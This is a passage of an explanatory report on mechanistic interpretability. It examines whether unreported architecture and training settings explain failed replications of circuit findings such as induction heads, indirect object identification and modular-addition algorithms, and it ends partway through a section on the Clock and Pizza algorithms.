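# Unreported Architecture Choices and the Replication of Mechanistic Interpretability Findings

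## Circuits, features and the settings that define a model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts that compute it. Researchers often compare it to reverse engineering a program, because they start with the trained network's weights, a very long list of numbers, and try to recover an algorithm that a person can follow. Each explanation starts from a particular trained model, so anyone who wants to check it needs either that model's weights or enough information to train a similar one. Small decisions in building and training a model can affect which parts form inside it.

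### How a transformer computes

The field mostly studies transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher its predicted probability of coming next.

The computation starts with a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each token, and that vector becomes the starting state of the token's position in the text. From then on every position carries a running vector that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It is hundreds of numbers long in a small model and can reach tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding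 AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final stream is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers added, which lets researchers ask how much a single component contributed to an answer.

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, and a head moves information from one position to another. For each position $i$ the head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query with the key of every position up to $i$ and uses the results to weight the values:

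$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. The weights $A_{ij}$ add up to one, and a head "attends" from $i$ to $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. The queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, while the values and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together.

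The MLP (multilayer perceptron) comes after attention and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to produce a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. The entries of the wider vector are the neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits.

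### The settings

A designer still has to make several architecture choices, which are decisions about the network's structure. Head count is the number of attention heads in each layer. Position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, which the attention scores above would otherwise ignore. Normalization rescales the stream to a standard size, often just before a layer reads it, to keep training stable. Initialization is a training setting that determines how the random starting weights are drawn.

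These choices are not always independent. In the small models of Elhage and colleagues, the width of the residual stream equals the number of heads times the size of each head, typically 12 times 64, so changing the number of heads requires changing the head size or the width too.

Training also depends on the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and the seed (the number that fixes the random draws, including the initial weights and the order of the data). Two models that share everything except the seed are retrained copies of each other. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) identifies a "model instance" by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. By that definition, a retrained copy is a new instance, and a circuit found in one model comes from a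 sample of one. Researchers who want to avoid retraining need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training.

### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

A feature is a direction or pattern in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) that represents something identifiable. For example, a model that reads "dog" may activate features for "animal" and "pet" (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Researchers look for directions that span multiple neurons because many single neurons, though easier to study, respond to several unrelated concepts.

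The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a second network whose encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature strengths, most of them zero, and whose decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from $z$. The standard version minimizes

$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second punishes having many features active at once. The researcher picks $\lambda$, the length of $z$ and a seed for the SAE itself. All three are analysis settings: they belong to the study of the model, and the model would be the same without them.

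A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The components may be heads and MLPs or, in more recent work, features. To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it by removing or replacing its output, then see how the behaviour changes. The simplest ablation sets the output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zero ablation in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant. They switched to mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts.

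In activation patching, a more targeted method, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the copied activation to chosen routes to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

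### Two recurring circuits

The best-known circuit is the induction head. When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat". The circuit has two heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position some information about the token just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, can then use this information to attend from the second "cat" to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and copy it.

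Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, in order to look for them in larger models. They also showed that the account depends on architecture. With standard attention, induction heads need at least two layers, because a key in a one-layer model contains nothing about the preceding token. When they changed the attention formula to let each head mix a token's key with the previous token's key, one-layer models gained an ability to use earlier context that they had lacked.

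The second circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this task. The circuit they found uses 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes, to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect the repeated "John". S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

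They measured faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model, using the difference between the logits of the two names. This difference averages 3.56 in the full model and is 0.46 lower when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated, so the circuit achieves 87% of the full model's performance. The circuit did less well on a harder test, in which they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, so the model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

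### Reproduction, replication and generalization

"It replicated" can mean several things, depending on what the second researcher kept fixed.

| Test | Trained weights | Architecture and training settings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Same | Same | Does the same analysis give the same result again? |
| Replication | New | Same, as far as the published description gives them | Does the claim hold for a retrained or rebuilt model? |
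| Generalization | New | Different on purpose, in size, design or data | Does the claim hold for other kinds of model? |

These meanings follow the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), with trained weights in place of data. Some disciplines reverse the two terms. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer science, used "replicability" for work that reuses the original authors' materials and "reproducibility" for work that starts afresh.

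The induction-heads paper by Olsson and colleagues was published with two outside comments, both under the heading "Replication". Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer attention-only transformers, the same kind of model as the original. When his team replaced the previous-token head's attention with a perfect previous-token pattern, they recovered 99% of the performance lost by ablating the head. These results are a replication, or close to one. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found heads that met the behavioural definition in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. His result bears on generalization, since other groups had trained those models at other sizes.

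Early results for the IOI circuit were more mixed. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names. This is not a failed replication of the GPT-2 small result, because they deliberately tested a different model.

### How a detail goes missing

Some details have not been published anywhere. The "Model Details" section of Elhage and colleagues' paper lists the number and size of the heads, the context length and the position scheme, and refers to another paper for the training data. It does not give the seed, optimizer or initialization scale, so anyone who rebuilds these models has to guess them. Others still found induction heads, so an unreported setting is not in itself evidence of a failed replication; the setting also has to matter to the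 claim.

Other details exist only in the code. Elhage and colleagues published a formula for how strongly each pair of heads interacts, but later discovered that a bug in their software library had computed a different quantity. The corrected diagram kept the main link between the previous-token head and the induction heads, but it also showed interactions that the original had filtered out. A reader who worked from the formula alone would have got a different diagram from the original and could not have told why.

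Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability projects by running their code as well as reading their reports. In one project, done by an AI research agent, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 between circuit and model, while the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had evaluated only a subset of the examples. Both runs found overlapping circuits, so this unreported choice affected the score more than the finding.

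A paper can also report a detail that later papers omit when they restate its claim. Elhage and colleagues used an unusual position scheme that adds position information only to queries and keys, keeping it out of the residual stream. They explain this in footnotes and an appendix, and note that a second way of building an induction head is possible when position information is in the stream. Rai and colleagues describe the induction circuit without the scheme, having set aside position embedding and normalization in a footnote on the ground that neither affects their discussion. Barez and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations "for simplicity" and cite the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues as precedent. These omissions are sensible in a survey, but they become a problem when a reader takes the survey's version as a description of the model.

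### Equal accuracy, different internals

If a researcher has to guess a setting when rebuilding a model, matching the original's accuracy is only weak evidence that the internals match too. A two-layer network with no nonlinear functions has output $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $G$, replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$ leaves every output the same but changes the hidden layer from $W_1x$ to $GW_1x$. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear networks at their minimum error and finds that networks computing the same function can still differ in what a simple decoder can read from the hidden layer, in how similar two inputs look inside, and in how well they tolerate noise. Equal accuracy therefore permits different internals, but language models are far from linear, so the result doesn't show how much two retrained transformers usually differ.

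Some of the differences are harmless. Rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, does not change a transformer's behaviour. The numbering of heads within a layer is also arbitrary, as Trott points out, so head 9 of one model need not match head 9 of its retrained copy.

Other difficulties are more fundamental and can arise within a single model. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that had been doing little took over the copying. They also found that a cruder circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so two different circuits can score similarly on the same weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the more general point that one circuit can support several interpretations and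 one interpretation can fit several circuits. This makes a comparison of single circuits ill-defined, so the paper compares families of circuits instead.

A claim of replication has to specify what is supposed to match. Trott lists five candidates: a component's function, its position in the network, the point in training at which it appears, its relations to other components, and its location in weight space. For example, if an induction head is in layer 6 of the original model but layer 5 of a retrained copy, the finding replicates by function but not by absolute position. Barez and colleagues make a coarser distinction between "weak universality", where models converge on the same algorithms, and "strong universality", where their internal representations also converge. They find better support for the weak form.

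## What papers report and what replication attempts found

Missing details can explain failed replications only if papers leave settings out and those gaps cause problems for people who repeat the work. The papers themselves provide evidence on the first point, while evidence on the second comes from a few scattered replication attempts.

### Where five papers state their settings

The check below is a small one, not a survey. It covers five papers that trained their own small transformers, because readers can download GPT-2 but need a paper's description to rebuild a model like these. One is the 2021 framework paper by Elhage and colleagues. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round to zero at 113. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues,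 2023) used the same task modulo 59. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tracked induction heads as they formed in two-layer models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trained tiny models on a symbolic version of the IOI task with six names and no other words.

| Paper | Heads | Position encoding | Normalization | Optimizer | Initialization scheme | Seeds |
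|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | Main text | Main text, footnotes, appendix | Left out of the equations | Not in the model details | Not in the model details | Not in the model details |
| Nanda and colleagues | Main text | Main text (learned) | Main text (none) | Main text (AdamW) | Not in the setup section; code released | Main text (five runs) |
| Zhong and colleagues | Appendix | Appendix | Appendix (none) | Appendix (AdamW) | Not stated; code released | Not stated; code released |
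| Singh and colleagues | Main text | Appendix or code | Footnote | Appendix | Appendix or code | Main text, for one comparison |
| Adhikari | Main text | Type not stated | Main text (none) | Main text (AdamW) | Not stated | Not stated |

All five papers give the number of heads, and most also cover normalization and the optimizer. The gaps are mostly in initialization and seeds, which are training settings rather than architecture choices. This is a slight problem for Zhong and colleagues, whose abstract says that small changes to initialization can alter the algorithm a network learns.

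The clearest architecture gap is Adhikari's position encoding. The paper does not specify whether the position embeddings were learned or fixed, although the two-head model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 70% without them. Someone rebuilding the model would probably use the default in TransformerLens, the software library Adhikari used, and might well get the same type of embedding.

Released code can also supply details that a paper's text leaves out. Nanda and colleagues published a notebook with download instructions for their checkpoints, and both Zhong and colleagues and Singh and colleagues link to their code. Only readers without the code have to guess the initialization. These five papers were hand-picked, so they cannot show how common any of this is, but they suggest that the premise of unreported choices is weaker for architecture than for initialization.

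### Attempts that retrained a model

Modular addition offers a way to see whether the initialization gap does any harm, since several groups have trained networks on it. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer treats each number as an angle. It stores the sines and cosines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$ for a few "key frequencies" $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, combines them into the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit close to a weighted sum of the terms

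$$\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every term peaks when $c$ is the right answer. Their main model used five frequencies.

They then trained four more copies with different seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. Removing the key frequencies from the logits made each copy worse than chance, while removing everything else improved its test loss. The algorithm therefore replicated across seeds, but a later reader who expected frequency 14 to appear again would have reported a failure.

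An outside attempt got much the same result. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* is an online release of two training runs with every checkpoint included. (In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right.) The larger run closely followed the 2023 design, with one layer, four heads, a width of 128, no normalization, and the same learning rate and weight decay. However, 575-lab's model has no bias terms, while Nanda and colleagues mention in an appendix that their MLP has them. The run passed 90% test accuracy at epoch 10,017, close to the original's figure of about 10,000, and four frequencies accounted for 92% of the variance in its embeddings. The finding therefore held despite a changed architecture detail and 575-lab's own random starting weights.

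In 2022 Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a similar network along their first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and found the numbers arranged in a circle. 575-lab copied that setting, with modulus 53, and got a shapeless blob. Its model had learned four frequencies of similar strength, so the two-dimensional plot captured only 29% of the variance and mixed several circles together. Projecting the same embeddings onto the plane of one frequency at a time recovered four clean circles. 575-lab attributes the blob to its architecture, which learns several frequencies at once, and does not identify any setting that Liu and colleagues failed to report.

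The other surprise was that 575-lab's own earlier run had ended differently, with five frequencies instead of four and 99.84% test accuracy instead of 100%, despite a byte-identical configuration and the same seed and data split. 575-lab attributes this to the order in which a GPU adds numbers, which can vary between sessions. The resulting rounding differences are minute, but training magnifies them over 40,000 steps, so even a complete list of settings would not have prevented the discrepancy.

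Other groups have looked for the algorithm in deliberately different networks to test whether the finding generalizes. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds it in a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time and has no attention. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) finds similar algorithms in transformers whose weights are limited to two or three values, though extra noise made them harder to interpret. However, Zhong and colleagues showed that attention strength and width can change which algorithm a network learns, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer MLPs use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers do.

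*Learning Transformer Programs*, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen, has been harder to replicate. It introduces a restricted transformer that researchers can convert into a readable Python program after training. One restriction is that each attention head must select exactly one position, so its behaviour can be written as a rule such as "look at the previous token". Two groups retrained these models with the original code.

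In *Reproduction Blog*, written for a deep learning course at TU Delft, Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues reran five small tasks with the published numbers of layers, heads and MLPs. Accuracy was close to the original for reversing a string (99.74%), counting tokens (99.95%) and sorting (99.98%). It was higher than the original for finding the most frequent token (82.07% against 75.69%), but much lower for a harder counting task called "double histogram" (64.11% against 98.40%). The students suspected that the original authors had adjusted some hyperparameters without reporting it.

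That is the closest case on record to the failure this report is about. The original paper trained five models per configuration and reported the test accuracy of the one that did best on validation data, which inflates the result when training is erratic. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain the gap, though, because Sochirca and colleagues retrained on the same task with five different amounts of data and scored between 63% and 68% every time. Their post does not give the seeds, so those runs may all have started from the same unlucky weights. Nobody seems to have traced the gap to a particular setting.

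The other group, Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, had more success. In *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, they also trained five models per configuration and kept the best. With the original hyperparameters, they matched or beat the published accuracy on most tasks. They complained of undocumented code and found a contradiction about architecture. The original paper's appendix describes a search over models with two or three layers, but its results list a one-layer model as the best for the counting task. This did not affect the replication, since their own one-layer model also reached 100%.

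Neither group tested the claim that makes this interpretability research. They compared accuracies but did not check whether a retrained model yields the same program. Oosterlaar and colleagues tried to read the extracted programs but found them too hard to follow. The original paper's sorting program, from a model with only two layers and four heads, is about 300 lines long.

In 2025 Gao and colleagues proposed training transformers with most of their weights held at zero, then pruning every part that a narrow task does not need, to leave a small circuit that a person can hope to read. To replicate this, a later researcher retrained such models with code modelled closely on the original release and added the pruning step, which the release lacked. On two of three tasks (choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and a simplified IOI task), the sparse models gave smaller circuits than an ordinary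 model with the same task loss. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends with a question mark, only some of the sparse models did.

The main claim mostly held up, but the circuits explained the models poorly. The researcher invented a nonsense task in which a male name called for the word "is" and a female name for "when". Pruning still produced a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the sensible version of the task. The researcher also pruned one model 100 times with different seeds. Many of the resulting circuits failed whenever the two names in a prompt had the same gender, although the full model handled 81% of those prompts correctly. The trained weights were the same in every run, so the pruning caused the failures. The researcher had also switched from mean ablation to zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, and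 later suspected that this had made them less faithful.

### Attempts on the original weights

Other researchers have re-examined models that anyone can download. An unreported architecture choice is unlikely to interfere with replication in these cases, because the files contain the whole model, but many other factors can.

Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does when a prompt contradicts something it knows. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall the fact and answer "Apple", or copy from the prompt and answer "Google". They concluded that attention affects which answer the model gives more than the MLPs do, and that a few specialized heads largely determine the answer by strengthening or suppressing the copying. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*,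 repeated the analysis on the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

The code was public but spread over several branches, and many scripts needed major changes or contained errors that altered the results. Ortu and colleagues had said that each model completes its prompts correctly when the false statement is absent, but this was true of only 5,179 out of 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small and 9,137 for Pythia. Dotsinski and colleagues pooled the two sets and filtered them again, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia.

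After these repairs, the main findings reappeared. In GPT-2 small, attention blocks favoured the copied answer by up to about 1.3 logits, compared with 0.7 for the MLPs, and a few late heads dominated. Ortu and colleagues had multiplied two of these heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In the rerun, the share rose from 5% to 46%. The claim that factual information sits at the subject of the sentence did not appear to hold in Pythia, and Dotsinski and colleagues argue that the original results hadn't supported it either.

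The findings held up less well in a newer model and with reworded prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the size of Pythia, boosting the two strongest factual heads raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. When the second half of the prompt became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the factual answer about half the time without any intervention. Much of the "copying mechanism" had therefore depended on the prompt repeating a sentence word for word.

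Sorting the prompts by subject gave the most telling result. Over half were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and most of these were about who made a product whose name begins with the maker's, such as "Honda Aviator", so the prompt already contained the answer. Boosting the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three subject categories, all technical or automotive. The analysis holds for the original paper's prompts, but its claims were too broad because those prompts were an unusual sample of factual questions.

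Results can also change when the method changes but the model does not. Hanna and colleagues (2023) worked out how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the one in the prompt and lower those of years before it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits this behaviour with circuit tracing, a newer technique from Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic. The technique depends on a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder learns to predict the outputs of the MLPs in the current layer and all later ones from a small number of active features. Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens and reimplemented the code that builds the graph of connections between features.

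Some of Goodfire's results matched the older account. The feature with the greatest influence on the answer "18" responds to later years in passages full of dates and promotes later years in the output. It even responds to a date in Roman numerals. But unlike the neurons Hanna and colleagues described, this feature doesn't adjust to the year in the prompt. It promotes 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature matters only when the starting year is between 6 and 14. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers.

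Differences between the two analyses could explain this. Hanna and colleagues selected neurons using statistics from many prompts. Goodfire selected features using the single prompt about 1711, then picked out by hand the ones with clear or interesting meanings. A search based on one year would be likely to find features that cover only a narrow range of years. Goodfire also suggests that scoring a feature in isolation may hide what it does in combination with others. None of this is evidence against the 2023 circuit, and the details of GPT-2's architecture did not cause the discrepancy.

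In the broadest and most recent attempt, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*) built an AI agent to redo six published circuit analyses. These included the IOI circuit in two models, the greater-than circuit, and a 64-head circuit in LLaMA-7B that tracks which object is in which box. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of each circuit's components, along with 20 prompts, and had only to work out what each component does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and project a component's output onto the vocabulary. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. A second AI model then judged which published description best matched each explanation.

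The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the human analyses. Haklay and colleagues focus mostly on why such scores are hard to trust. One reason is that the published answers can be wrong or vague. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Whether that makes the agent right depends on how strict the label is meant to be. The head may well behave as described on IOI prompts and differently elsewhere.

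The agent may also have known the answers beforehand. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude had memorized the published findings for at least one task and could guess others from superficial cues. A much simpler system, which gave the model a fixed batch of results and did not let it run experiments, scored about as well. A high score could therefore mean that the finding is sound, that the model had memorized it, or that the roles are easy to guess from the prompts.

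### What caused the mismatches

| Attempt | Weights | What matched | Main mismatch | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575-lab, modular addition | Retrained | Several clean frequencies | No circle in the standard plot; identical settings gave different frequencies | Analysis setting, possibly architecture; GPU rounding |
| Sochirca and colleagues, Transformer Programs | Retrained | Accuracy on three of five tasks | 64% against 98% on one task | Unknown; unreported hyperparameters suspected |
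| Oosterlaar and colleagues, Transformer Programs | Retrained | Accuracy on most tasks, often better | Contradictory range of layers in the paper | Reporting error with no effect on the result |
| Weight-sparse circuits | Retrained | Smaller circuits on two of three tasks | Circuits unfaithful to the model | Analysis setting |
| Dotsinski and colleagues, facts against copying | Original | Main findings in both models | Weak in Llama 3.1 and for most subjects | Overbroad claim; faulty data and code |
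| Goodfire, greater-than | Original | Features that favour later years | Features ignore the year in the prompt | Analysis setting |
| Haklay and colleagues, six circuits | Original | Many component roles | Some heads do not fit their labels | Overbroad or subjective labels |

None of the seven attempts traces a failure to an architecture choice that the original paper left out. The only candidate is the double-histogram result, where a missing setting is suspected but could as easily be a training setting. Analysis settings and overbroad claims account for most of the other failures. Outside the table, Miller and colleagues (2024) reimplemented published circuits and found that faithfulness scores also depend on an analysis setting, the type of ablation.

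A count of zero is weak evidence here because the seven attempts barely tested the premise. Three used the original weights. Of the four that retrained a model, three started from the original code or something close to it, which specifies whatever the text leaves out. Only 575-lab's run comes close to rebuilding a model from a published description, and the main finding replicated there. None of the seven attempts ran a proper test, which would involve rebuilding several models from the papers' text alone, guessing the missing settings in different ways, and checking whether the circuits change.

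These replication attempts are evidence against the stronger claim that missing architecture details are a leading reason interpretability findings fail to replicate. Most of the problems came from prompts, pruning, labels and broken scripts.

### Why few replications are published

Seven attempts is few for a field of this size, and only one, the study by Dotsinski and colleagues, lists a public peer review. The others include a course assignment, a company's research post and a page that accompanies model files. Other attempts have surely gone unrecorded.

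The computing time needed for small models is within reach of a university group. 575-lab trained its larger model in about 21 minutes on one GPU. Dotsinski and colleagues used 57 hours of GPU time for their final results, on models of up to eight billion parameters, and about 40 more for tests and failed runs. The harder part was merging branches, fixing scripts and finding out that half the prompts did not match their description.

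Researchers who have attempted replications say that rerunning released code is usually easy but rarely exposes a mistake. They say that rewriting the experiment from scratch is much more likely to reveal bugs and poor design choices, but it takes a long time and earns little credit. One researcher reimplemented several published circuit experiments mainly because the code was useful for a software library. Students did much of the work described here, because a replication makes a good assignment. Four of the five people who wrote the Amsterdam study by Dotsinski and colleagues gave student addresses.

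The need for novelty also affects what gets written up. Dotsinski and colleagues added a new model, new prompts and an analysis by subject. Haklay and colleagues built an agent and proposed a new way to score explanations, and Goodfire was trying out a new tool. Any of them could have reported only that the result held, but that would probably have been hard to publish.

Some researchers doubt that the shortage of replications is as bad as it looks. AI safety researchers often repeat a new result within days and post the outcome on social media. One repeated parts of a much-discussed paper in three hours on the day it appeared. Later papers also replicate earlier ones. The groups that found Fourier algorithms in recurrent and ternary networks were checking Nanda and colleagues' result, whether or not they called it a replication. But popular findings get more of these checks than obscure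 ones, and quick informal checks leave a poor record of failures, because a researcher who cannot get something to work in an afternoon has little reason to announce it. The published attempts may therefore make the field look more reliable than it is. They could also make it look less reliable, if people choose to repeat the papers they already distrust.

AI agents could make replication much cheaper. The agent built by Haklay and colleagues worked through six circuits in 6,382 tool calls. The main worry is that agents will repeat memorized answers, and newer models will have been trained on more of the literature. Retraining the model under study would help, because an agent that has memorized which heads in GPT-2 small copy the name would still have to find them by experiment in a retrained copy.

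## How attention and width change the algorithm for modular addition

No replication attempt so far has traced a failure to an unreported architecture choice, so the best evidence that such choices matter comes from researchers who changed them on purpose. Modular addition is a convenient task for this because the networks are small enough for researchers to write down what they compute as equations. The network gets two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, both smaller than a fixed modulus $p$, and has to output the remainder of $a+b$ after division by $p$. With $p=12$ this is clock arithmetic, where 8 + 6 = 2 because six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

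### The Clock

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied treats each number $a$ as an angle $wa$, with $w = 2\pi k/p$ for frequency $k$, which puts it at the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle. To add two angles, the network can multiply and combine their coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The output matrices then compare this point with the position of each candidate answer $c$, which gives the logit

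$$Q^{\text{Clock}}_{abc} = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues later named this the Clock algorithm. On a 12-hour dial with $k=1$, each hour spans 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The right answer, 2, gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

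The network needs several frequencies because, with 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out.

The difficult step is multiplication. An MLP can add its inputs and cut off negative values, but it has no direct way to multiply two of them. Attention does, because a head's output is an attention weight times a value, and both can depend on the input. In the main model of Nanda and colleagues, the attention that a head paid to $a$ was close to

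$$0.5 + \gamma\big[\cos w(a+\theta) - \cos w(b+\theta)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are constants for that head. In two of the four heads, the values carried sines and cosines of the same frequency, so weight times value produced the products that the identities need. The attention patterns of the other two heads varied in opposite directions and cancelled out, which left the pair simply strengthening the embeddings. The MLP completed the calculation. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

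### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59 to see what happens when attention can't multiply. In one version, they fixed every attention weight at the same constant, so the MLP receives, in effect, only the sum of the two embeddings. This network still reached 100% accuracy, using a method they called the Pizza.

It starts with the same circle but works inside it, with the midpoint of the two numbers' positions:

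$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. On the 12-hour dial, 1 + 1, 8 + 6 and 3 + 11 all equal 2. Their midpoints are at different distances from the centre, but their angles are 30°, 210° and 30°, which are opposite directions along the same line. The region closest to each line is shaped like two opposite pizza slices, so finding the answer means working out which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

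Since a midpoint can be at either end of its line, the network has to treat 30° and 210° alike. Doubling the angle does this, because both become 60°, the position of 2. The network can double an angle with absolute values, thanks to the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. A pair of ReLU neurons (ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero) can compute an absolute value, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. The resulting logit is

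$$Q^{\text{Pizza}}_{abc} = \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

This is the Clock's logit times a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. For 8 + 6 the factor is $\cos 30°$, so the right answer gets about 0.87 instead of 1. For 1 + 7, whose numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, the Clock still gives the right answer a logit of 1, but the Pizza gives every candidate 0. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, as it is for 2 + 8 and 3 + 9, so the three sums can't be told apart by their midpoints.

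An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak logits. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers far apart on one circle may be close on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the largest circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings, accuracy dropped to 32.8%, and the errors clustered at particular values of $a-b$. Keeping three circles raised accuracy to 91.4%. A network with standard attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles, and its errors with a single circle did not depend on $a-b$.

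### Two measurements

To sort large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two scores. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings:

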